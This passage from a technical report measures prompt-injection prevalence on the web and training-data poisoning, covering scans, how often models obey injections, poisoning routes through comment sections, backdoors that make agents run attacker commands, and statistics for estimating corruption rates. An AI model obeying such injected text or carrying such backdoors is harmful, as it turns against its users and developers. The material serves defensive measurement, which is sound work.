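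The cases are very unevenly spread, although the two rates look similar. An affected host has 34 affected pages on average, and one prompt asking for a story appeared on 1,463 pages across two hosts. Site operators placed 81% of the injections themselves. A single server setting can add the same text to every page, so Khodayari and colleagues consider hosts the better unit for counting these cases. They prefer to count pages on job boards and marketplaces, where different people write each listing.

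The count also depends on what the operator regards as an attack. Khodayari and colleagues classified these cases together with another 3,312 found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. More than half of the prompts were meant to disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal data or copyright and 3,100 to expose bots, and some prompts fell into several categories. Only 13, on ten pages, were meant to extract secrets. Even if all ten pages were in the Common Crawl sample, the rate for such prompts would be one page in 120 million, roughly a thousandth of the overall rate.

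Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, presenting each page in four formats. Most models ignored the injections. Overall, the models followed 3.9% of them in plain text and 1.1% in HTML, although the HTML was often too long for the models to process. Small open models followed 8% in plain text, and closed-source models followed 0.6% across all formats.

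Multiplying these figures by the page rate gives a very rough estimate that a small model reading plain text would obey an injection on about 0.6 pages per million, and a closed-source model on about 0.05 pages per million. This assumes that the 100 test prompts represent the affected pages, but the sample gave a prompt found on one page the same weight as a prompt found on a thousand. The models were also only summarising and had no tools to misuse.

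### Google's scan and later ones

Brunner, Liu and Pande (2026) at Google, in *AI threats in the wild*, also searched Common Crawl, using a three-stage filter. They first matched common phrases, then had the Gemini model judge whether the suspicious text belonged to the document's narrative, and finally reviewed the results by hand. They needed the later stages because most of the initial matches were harmless text from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. One awkward case is *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by the security team Unit 42, which quotes many malicious prompts but opens with a helpful instruction to machines, a "Directive for AI agents" not to follow those prompts.

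Google's team found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep agents away, along with a few prompts aimed at stealing data or deleting files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so it is hard to tell whether this growth is real. It could easily be chance if cases rose from 25 to 33, but not if they rose from 2,500 to 3,300. If the growth were real and continued at that pace, malicious cases would triple in a year.

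The attacks Google saw were mostly crude. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated campaigns, though it did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling. Some attackers now want money, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes sites found by the company Zscaler that hid text to push agents into cryptocurrency payments.

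*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for the security company Signals Corps, examined the headers of 217 million page responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September crawl. Headers on 7,959 sites addressed AI systems, nearly always to point them to another resource. Thirty sites had headers containing attempted prompt injections, and 22 of those were pranks. Matching on header names alone would also have flagged 910 sites whose headers were not aimed at AI.

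Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 files in a format that some sites use to describe themselves to language models. Most came from a random sample of hosts. The results show how much the definition matters:

| What counts as an injection | Files | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mild steering, such as "focus on these pages" | 3,793 | 6,500 per million |
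| Promotion, such as "always recommend our product" | 102 | 175 per million |
| A classic injection, confirmed by reading | 4 | 7 per million |

The search returned ten files in the most serious category, but six were false matches, including two from a blog explaining how language models work. Of the four genuine cases, one asked the reader to become a catgirl and another was a researcher's clearly labelled trap. A later Signals Corps scan, listed alongside Andrews' article, found two injection attempts in the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites, or 18 per million. With so few cases, the difference between this rate and Common Crawl's could easily be due to chance.

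### What the scans miss

These figures are lower bounds on the number of injections. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers, so it contains little social media. It also lacks the e-mail, support tickets and internal documents that many agents read. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and serve everyone else a clean page. Andrews found 139 sites that recorded in a header whether they classified the visitor as an AI bot, so some servers already make the distinction this requires.

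A phrase search finds only the wordings on its list. Unit 42 catalogued 22 techniques that attackers use to build injections, including invisible characters, several layers of encoding, instructions split into pieces and instructions in other languages. Khodayari and colleagues' search would miss many of these, as well as any text inside an image. We don't know how many cases it missed, so we can't reliably scale 8 per million up to a full rate.

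The rate of harmful injections that a particular assistant meets could also be lower than the published figure. Many of the prompts are jokes or notices to scrapers, and some never reach the model. Headers carried 45% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, but many tools that fetch pages discard headers. The rate was lower on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones, so an assistant that mostly reads well-known sites should meet fewer injections than one that reads pages at random. However, job listings and shopping sites had higher rates even among fairly popular domains.

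None of these scans counts false statements. No list of injection phrases would find the Reddit joke about putting glue on pizza, because the joke contains no instruction to a machine. In the passages an assistant retrieves to answer questions, factual errors may be far more common than injections, and measuring how often they occur requires checking facts.

Khodayari and colleagues checked archived copies of the affected pages. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already contained an injection at that time, as did 66% of those with a copy from a year earlier. This shows that many injections last, but not how fast the total is growing, because the sample excluded pages whose owners had removed an injection before October 2025. In January 2026, the researchers reloaded the pages that had injections in their HTML and found that about a third of those injections were gone.

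### Auditing one's own inputs

Since published rates are for other people's inputs, an operator needs an audit. The procedure is simple, though it can be laborious:

1. Choose the unit, for example one tool output, and save each one exactly as the model receives it. A page fetched again later may have changed, or the server may send a different version to a person's browser.
2. Draw a random sample from all the saved inputs, including those that no detector flagged. A sample of flagged inputs or user complaints measures precision at best.
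3. Have people label the sample without seeing the detector's scores, and have two of them label some of the same items to see how often they disagree. They should read the raw text, because 87% of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' collection were invisible to someone viewing the page.
4. Keep the sources separate, and weight each source's rate by its share of the inputs.

The last step is stratified sampling, which means sampling each source separately. The office assistant from the first section draws a tenth of its inputs from the web, where corruption is far more common than in the company's files. A simple random sample of 3,000 inputs would contain about 300 web pages, about three of them corrupted, and would estimate the overall rate at 0.11% with a standard error of 0.06 percentage points. Taking 1,500 inputs from each source reduces the standard error to 0.035 points. A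 simple random sample would have to be three times as large to match that. If the mix of sources changes, the operator can also recalculate ε from the separate rates without labelling anything new.

A detector can screen far more inputs than people can read, but the operator then has to correct its count for its errors.

### What a clean sample rules out

Often the audit finds nothing. This doesn't mean that the rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If a share ε of inputs is corrupted, the probability that n independent samples contain no corrupted input is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

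(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so ε ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

The formula that gave the limit for a detector with no false alarms can also be solved for the number of clean samples needed to rule out a given corruption rate. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 or higher, the operator needs 299,572 clean samples, calculated as ln(0.05) / ln(0.99999).

| Rate to rule out | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|
| 7.7% | 38 |
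| 0.55% | 541 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The first two rates are switching points from the earlier examples. In the running example, 38 clean passages are enough to conclude that the assistant should follow every passage and ignore its detector. When following a corrupted input does ten times as much harm as following a sound one does good, the number rises to 541. Labelling either sample takes somewhere between an afternoon and a few days. The switching point is 1 in 100,000 when the harm is about 100,000 times the gain, as it might be for an agent that can move a company's money. Testing for a rate that low takes about 300,000 inputs. At one minute each, labelling them takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work.

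The sample also has to contain no corrupted inputs. If it contains one, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the operator has to sample about 474,000 inputs to rule out the same rate. Even if the true rate is only one in a million, a sample of 300,000 has a 26% chance of containing at least one corrupted input. If reviewers recognise only 80% of corrupted inputs, the operator needs a sample of about 375,000 to rule out the same rate, even when the reviewers find none.

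Stratifying can raise the upper limit on ε. If the office assistant's 3,000 sampled inputs are all clean, the limit is 0.1% with a simple random sample. It is 0.18% with 1,500 inputs from each source, because each company file in the sample represents more of the total. Operators should therefore sample the sources in proportion to their use if they expect to find no corrupted inputs, and take more from the riskier source if they expect to find some.

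The formula also assumes independent samples, but injections cluster by site. Suppose an operator samples 300,000 pages, 30 from each of 10,000 sites, and an affected site carries the injection on every page. The operator then has only 10,000 independent observations, so the limit is 0.03%, thirty times higher than if all the pages were independent. Sampling sites first and then one page from each avoids the problem, as long as the operator weights each site by how often the assistant reads it.

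A random audit is also unlikely to catch an attack like Zou and colleagues'. If attackers have targeted one in every 100,000 questions, a sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including a targeted one. The operator can also sample the questions whose answers an attacker would most want to change, such as those about the company's bank details or competing products. This second sample can't be used to estimate the overall rate, so its results should stay separate from the random sample's.

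## Estimating how much training data is poisoned and how much is enough

Nobody has a direct count of the poisoned documents in a large training corpus. A scan for prompt injections can look for telltale phrases, but poisoned training text need not contain any. These corpora contain billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so people can read only a tiny sample. Most commercial developers also do not publish their corpora.

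Researchers can count suspect documents when they know the sources in advance. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched pages in FineWeb, a public web corpus, against a database of state media outlets and found that state media supplied as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. No such database lists an unknown attacker, so the best available estimates are of how many documents an attacker could reach.

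### Following a comment into the training data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, made such an estimate for public comment sections, using a method they call HALFLIFE. It concerns pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, mostly of web pages. For a planted comment to enter that corpus, the page has to have a comment section, the comment has to survive when software reduces the page to plain text, and the page has to pass the developer's filters. HALFLIFE multiplies the three probabilities, each conditional on the stages before it:

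P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To estimate the first number, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for signs of a comment platform. They replaced the comments in stored copies of pages, not on live sites, with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran the copies through the text extractor and filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

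| Stage | Share that passes | Left from a million crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The language filters remove more than half of the pages that reach them, so the result would be different for a model trained on other languages. Pages with planted comments passed all three filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments, so the filters do little to remove planted text in particular.

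Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with the 0.067% of Dolma 3 documents that come from Wikipedia, a target in earlier research. On these figures, comment sections expose about twice as much data as Wikipedia. The real difference is probably larger, because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, most of which the filters discard, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents that remain. If pages with comments pass the filters about as often as other pages, roughly 2.4% of the remaining documents (3.4% × 71.9%) could carry a planted comment.

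All of these figures estimate how much of the data an attacker could poison, not how much is poisoned now. The actual rate would be 0.13% only if someone planted a comment on every page with a comment section and no site removed any. Many sites would block the attempt earlier by requiring an account. In a separate tally of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429 (23%) let people post without one. Counting only those pages lowers the estimate to about 0.03%. This still doesn't account for moderators and spam filters, whose effects can't be seen in a stored page.

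Breaking the estimate into stages also helps a defender see where to block a route. If the text extractor dropped all comments, the second factor would be zero. Poisoning through advertisements already fails at this stage. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in stored pages and found no text advertisements, because the content loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. They then rendered 10,000 pages in full and still found no extractable text written by an advertiser.

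Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, planted gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, but claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65%.

### Effects on trained models

To test the effect of such comments, Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing a little poison that praised one of two rivals, for example Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted name than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size. The first number in each cell is for the model after pretraining. The second is for the same model after instruction tuning, which uses clean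 example conversations to teach it to act as an assistant.

| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens poisoned | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 |

At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The test used only 20 pairs of statements for each of three rivalries, so an effect of two or three points is hard to distinguish from no effect.

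Larger models can also retain more of the poison's effect after clean post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus so that the model, working as an agent, would run an attacker's command. After clean post-training, they gave each model 32 attempts at every triggered prompt. The 0.6-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once on 13.1% of prompts, the 1.7-billion model on 51.9%, and the 4-billion model on 92.7%. Clean tuning may weaken a general preference for a brand more easily than a response to a trigger absent from the tuning data, but neither study tested this explanation.

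The wording of the poisoned documents also mattered. A second set, worded differently but making up the same 0.1% of the corpus, achieved only 3.2% on the largest model.

### From a percentage to a count

Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, set it at 0.1%. They considered this practical because Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of an open model's training data and an attacker could alter an estimated 6.5% of Wikipedia, or nearly 0.3% of all the training data. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. The simplest, which makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger, worked even at 0.001%. But every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given percentage was always the same amount of poison, and the experiment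 could not show whether the percentage or the amount mattered.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, gave the larger models proportionally more text, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. The attack was again meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. It failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

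The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. At the standard allowance of about 20 training tokens per parameter, this fixed amount becomes a smaller and smaller share:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Number of such documents in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
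| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If 250 documents were still enough in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the poisoned share would be one token in 36 million. That is an extrapolation, since the experiments used at most 260 billion tokens.

Souly and colleagues also continued the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to do the same, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to these results, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples:

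success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Each additional poisoned example reduces the exponent by 10%, which moves the success rate towards 1. Dataset size has little influence by this formula, since an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate when n rises from 1,000 to 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula.

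The results from Graf and colleagues fit the same pattern. Their models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so poisoning 0.1% of the text for the 65-million-parameter model or 0.01% for the 709-million-parameter model takes a little under 3 million tokens. At that amount, the effect before tuning was 18.6 points for the smaller model and 17.6 for the larger. With a tenth as much poison, the effects were 9.5 and 11.1 points.

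### How the number depends on the behaviour

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and other behaviours take more documents to teach. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models typically began to accept a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents about it, and implausible ones took more. Hu and colleagues tried 2,500 documents with a version of their backdoor that was harder to plant. In a single run, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each.

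Souly and colleagues also did not show that their backdoors survive realistic post-training. They almost entirely removed the language-switching backdoor from the 6.9-billion-parameter model by training it on 2,000 German questions with English answers. This was an easy test for the defence, because a developer unaware of the backdoor would not know to choose those examples.

### When clean data dilutes poison

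Some effects do depend on what share of the corpus the inserted text makes up. In *Hubble* (2025), models memorized inserted text better when the rest of the corpus was smaller, so a password that appears once is safer in a large corpus than in a small one.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) may explain the difference. Its theory concerns the loss of general performance on clean text, not the success of a backdoor. In its simplified model, each training example carries information about one of many features, and the learner caps the influence of any single example at a level τ (tau). A higher cap keeps more of the information in rare, extreme examples but also lets a poisoned example do more damage. A larger value of the parameter q means that extreme examples are rarer in the clean data.

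Suppose first that each feature has only a few clean examples. A poisoned example then dominates the feature it lands on and causes a squared error proportional to τ². The share of features hit is proportional to ε, so, leaving out constants, the total loss is

τ^(−q) + ετ²

where the first term is the information lost to the cap. The loss is smallest when the two terms are about equal, which happens at τ = ε^(−1/(q+2)), and it is then proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

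If every feature has many clean examples, they outweigh the poison, which shifts each feature by only about ετ. The loss becomes

(τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)²

and its smallest value is proportional to ε^(2−2/q). For q = 2, the two exponents are 1/2 and 1. Reducing the poisoned share to a hundredth therefore reduces the loss to a tenth when clean examples are scarce and to a hundredth when they are plentiful.

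When clean data is scarce, the number of features affected roughly equals the number of poisoned examples, so the damage depends on that number. When clean data is plentiful, the damage depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. A backdoor resembles the first case because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it provides almost no counterexamples. However, Halder and colleagues did not model backdoors, and they present even the link between their theory and ordinary language-model training as a hypothesis.

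Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

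Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned lists alone do not show whether German goes with Michael or with number lists, and that the clean lists settle the question. They express this in a simple regression model. With n_p poisoned examples and n_c closely matching clean ones, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

With their illustrative constants (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L rises from 3% with no clean examples to 76% with 100,000. The number of poisoned examples sets L's upper limit, which is 77% here. The experiments covered only fine-tuning and mostly small language models. Still, a developer who tested the poisoned source by training a model on it alone would have found nothing wrong.

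### Accepting sources below a corruption rate

A developer might accept any training source in which fewer than 0.1% of the documents are poisoned. For the 13-billion-parameter model in the table, that rule could let in about 155,000 poisoned documents, more than 600 times the number that was enough to poison it. If k documents are enough to plant the behaviour a developer fears, the poisoned share of a corpus of N documents has to stay below k/N, which falls as the corpus grows.

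That allowance covers all sources combined, so the corruption rate within one source is a poor guide to its danger. A source of a million documents with a 0.1% corruption rate contributes 1,000 poisoned documents, while a source of 10,000 documents with a 1% rate contributes 100.

The harm is not proportional to ε, so the straight lines that described fixed policies earlier do not apply here either. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250.

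An audit cannot realistically enforce such a low limit. If all documents were as long as the poisoned ones, 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens would be 1 in 620,000. By the 3/n rule, ruling out that rate takes about 1.9 million clean samples, or more than 15 years of labelling. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the corpus. Reviewers would also have to recognise poison that may look like a list of numbers.

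Filters are more practical, because a false alarm removes only one training document. In the same corpus, a filter with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% would have a precision of about 0.015%, yet the developer would lose only 1% of the sound data. The TPR matters much more. To leave 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, an attacker would have to get 2,500 as far as the filter if its TPR is 90%, and 25,000 if it is 99%. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall (another name for the TPR).

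Developers can also set rules by source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes topic filters for Russian-language data, added because of Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the rest of a page and treating pages as riskier if new comments appear between crawls. These rules limit how many documents an attacker can place, and they don't require an estimate of ε. Training on separate partitions of the data, covered in a later section, limits the effect of a given number of poisoned documents.

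## Estimating the current rate from unlabelled inputs

An audit may be out of date by the time reviewers finish it, but a detector scores every input as it arrives, and recording the share it flags takes little extra work. That share includes false alarms and leaves out missed attacks, so it is not itself the corruption rate. But an operator who knows the detector's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) can estimate the corruption rate from it.

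### The label shift assumption

The calculation requires the TPR and FPR to be the same in deployment as in the calibration set, which label shift guarantees. Let p stand for probabilities in the calibration set and q for probabilities in deployment, with x an input and y its class, sound or corrupted. Label shift means that

p(x | y) = q(x | y) for every x and y, while p(y) and q(y) may differ

Label shift assumes that each class looks the same in the training data and the new data, and that only the class proportions differ. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the example of diseases, which cause symptoms. An epidemic makes pneumonia more common without changing what it looks like on an X-ray. The main alternative, covariate shift, holds p(y | x) fixed, so that a cough always indicates pneumonia with the same probability.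 This is wrong during an epidemic, when a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia, just as a suspicious page is more likely to be an attack when attacks become more common.

Lipton and colleagues also require that the calibration set contain every class that occurs in deployment, and that the classifier's outputs differ enough between classes to tell them apart. With two classes, the second condition is met whenever the TPR and FPR differ. The next section explains how to check whether label shift itself holds.

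### From the share flagged to the corruption rate

The detector flags a share TPR of the corrupted inputs and a share FPR of the sound ones, so

share flagged = ε × TPR + (1 − ε) × FPR

Solving for ε gives the estimate

ε̂ = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the detector from the first section, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, flags 6.7% of inputs in deployment. The estimated corruption rate is (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 1.7 / 85, or 2%. Using the flagged share as the estimate would overstate the rate more than threefold.

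Epidemiologists know this formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a paper from 1978. By 2002, a version for any number of classes was already standard. Lipton and colleagues later named it black box shift estimation, because it needs only a classifier's outputs, and proved bounds on its error. The method has three steps:

1. On labelled calibration data, record the share of inputs with each combination of predicted and true class. This table is the confusion matrix.
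2. In deployment, record the share of inputs that the classifier assigns to each class.
3. Solve a system of linear equations, one for each predicted class ŷ, for the weights w(y) = q(y) / p(y):

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ, y) × w(y), summed over the true classes y

Each weight is the factor by which a class has become more or less common. If half the calibration set is corrupted, the equations for the same detector are

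flagged: 0.067 = 0.45 × w(corrupted) + 0.025 × w(sound)

not flagged: 0.933 = 0.05 × w(corrupted) + 0.475 × w(sound)

The solution is w(corrupted) = 0.04 and w(sound) = 1.96. Multiplying 0.04 by the calibration rate of 50% gives 2% again. With more classes, an operator can estimate separate rates for injections, false claims and spam, if the classifier can tell them apart.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies the two-class formula to security flaws in skills, which are add-on packages for agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of them. On 200 hand-labelled skills, its TPR was 82.5% and its FPR 5.8%, which gives a corrected rate of 26.5%. The correction is small because false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel at this rate. They cancel exactly when ε = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is about 25% for this classifier and 33% for the one in the example. The share flagged is too high when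 the corruption rate is below that point and too low when it is above. The 95% margin on the corrected rate is about five percentage points either way, because the labelled set has only 63 flawed and 137 sound skills.

### Impossible estimates and silent detectors

Sampling error can push the estimate below 0% or above 100%. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, give the example of a classifier that is right 80% of the time on both classes but assigns every input in a batch to the first class. The formula then puts the first class at 133% and the second at −33%. For a detector, the estimate is negative whenever the share flagged is below the FPR. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero. Sipka and colleagues instead find the non-negative class shares, adding up to one, that make the observed counts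 most probable. With two classes this gives the same answer as cutting the estimate off at 0% or 100%, but with more classes the answers can differ.

Some inputs may be corrupted even when the estimated rate is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge that caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. No correction can recover the true rate from that result. If an operator knew that the judge caught 20% of individual failures, n inputs without a flag would at least give an upper limit of about 15/n on the rate, five times the 3/n for a clean audit. But the 20% was a share of patterns, while the judge's flags applied to single turns of a conversation, so the two figures could not be combined this way.

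### The likelihood method

Black box shift estimation usually counts each input simply as flagged or not. A page that the detector considers 99% likely to be corrupted then counts the same as one at 51%. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), proposed a method that uses the probabilities themselves. It looks for the corruption rate that makes the deployment inputs most likely, using a procedure called expectation–maximisation, or EM:

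1. Start with the corruption rate in the calibration set as the current estimate.
2. Correct each input's probability from the calibration rate to the current estimate, using the log-odds correction from the second section.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. The average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose half the calibration set is corrupted, and in deployment the classifier gives five pages probabilities of 90%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10% of being corrupted. In the first round there is nothing to correct, since the current estimate is still the calibration rate, and the average is 30%. In the second round the odds of corruption fall from 1 to 1 to 3 to 7, so every page's odds are multiplied by 3/7:

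| Pages | Original probability | Original odds | Corrected odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 9 | 3.86 | 79.4% |
| Two | 20% | 0.25 | 0.107 | 9.7% |
| Two | 10% | 0.111 | 0.048 | 4.5% |

The average is now 21.6%. The next two rounds give 18.0% and 16.3%, and the estimate settles at about 14.4%. Five pages are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the arithmetic is the same for a million pages.

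Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might get stuck at a local maximum. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proved that the likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

In their own experiment, Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on equal shares of two artificial classes and applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with other shares. These are averages over ten runs:

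| True share | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Both methods' estimates erred towards the 50% share in the training data, but EM's erred less. When the true share was 10%, correcting the classifier with EM's estimate still raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% it reached when corrected with the true share.

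The same calculation can also test whether the rate has changed. Twice the logarithm of the ratio of the likelihood at the new estimate to that at the old rate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for two classes. In the experiment, the test detected the change in all ten runs at every share other than 50%, and raised no false alarm at 50%. Lipton and colleagues use a simpler test. Under label shift, the rate has changed if and only if the share flagged has changed, so an operator can compare the share flagged in deployment with that in the calibration set.

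### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

A classifier is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives an 80% probability of being corrupted, 80% are corrupted. Neural networks are often overconfident, which makes the likelihood method's estimate wrong no matter how much data it uses.

Suppose a detector is right 80% of the time on both clean and corrupted inputs, and was tuned on equal shares of each. Its calibrated probabilities of corruption would be 80% for a flagged input and 20% for an unflagged one. If 10% of inputs in deployment are corrupted, the detector flags 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of all inputs, and the likelihood method correctly returns 10% from the calibrated probabilities. If the detector outputs 95% and 5% instead, those probabilities imply a false positive rate of 5% when the true rate is 20%, so the method attributes too many flags to corrupted inputs. It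 solves 0.95ε + 0.05(1 − ε) = 0.26 for the corrupted share ε and returns 23%.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) analyses a case of this kind, where the error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the distance between the old rate and the new one. This is a problem for trust policies, because the calibration set may be half corrupted and the deployment almost clean.

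The usual remedy is to adjust the classifier's outputs using labelled calibration data. Temperature scaling makes the probabilities less extreme by dividing the scores behind them by a constant. This is often not enough, because it can leave one class's probabilities too high on average. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds a constant for each class. With this correction, Garg and colleagues found that the likelihood method had a squared error 2 to 10 times lower than black box shift estimation, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage disappeared when they ran the likelihood method on only the predicted classes, so the gain comes from the detail in the probabilities.

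### How large the error is

For two classes, the approximate variance of the confusion-matrix estimate is

[ f(1 − f)/m + ε² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − ε)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₂ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

where f is the share flagged among m unlabelled inputs, and the calibration set has n₁ corrupted and n₂ sound inputs. The three terms are the sampling errors in the share flagged, the TPR and the FPR. The standard error is the square root of the total. For the detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, at a true rate of 2%, it comes to:

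| Labelled corrupted inputs | Labelled sound inputs | Unlabelled inputs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.25 |

At low corruption rates, most of the error in the estimated rate comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, which the operator measures on labelled sound inputs. Extra unlabelled inputs therefore barely help until the operator has labelled enough sound ones, and extra labelled attacks do not help.

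An audit that labels 2,000 random inputs from deployment would estimate the same rate with a standard error of 0.31 points, compared with 0.85 in the first row, which also takes 2,000 labels. A detector is still worth calibrating because the operator can reuse the calibration set every day for as long as label shift holds, whereas each new audit needs new labels.

An operator can also combine the two. Prediction-powered inference, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes it, starts from the rate in a labelled random sample and adjusts it according to how far the detector's flag rate in that sample differs from its flag rate in a much larger unlabelled set. With this detector, the adjustment would reduce the standard error of a 1,000-input audit only from 0.44 to about 0.39 percentage points, so most of the precision would still come from the labelled sample.

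Lipton and colleagues proved a bound for any number of classes k. Up to a constant, the squared error in the weights is at most

(1/σ²) × ( ‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m )

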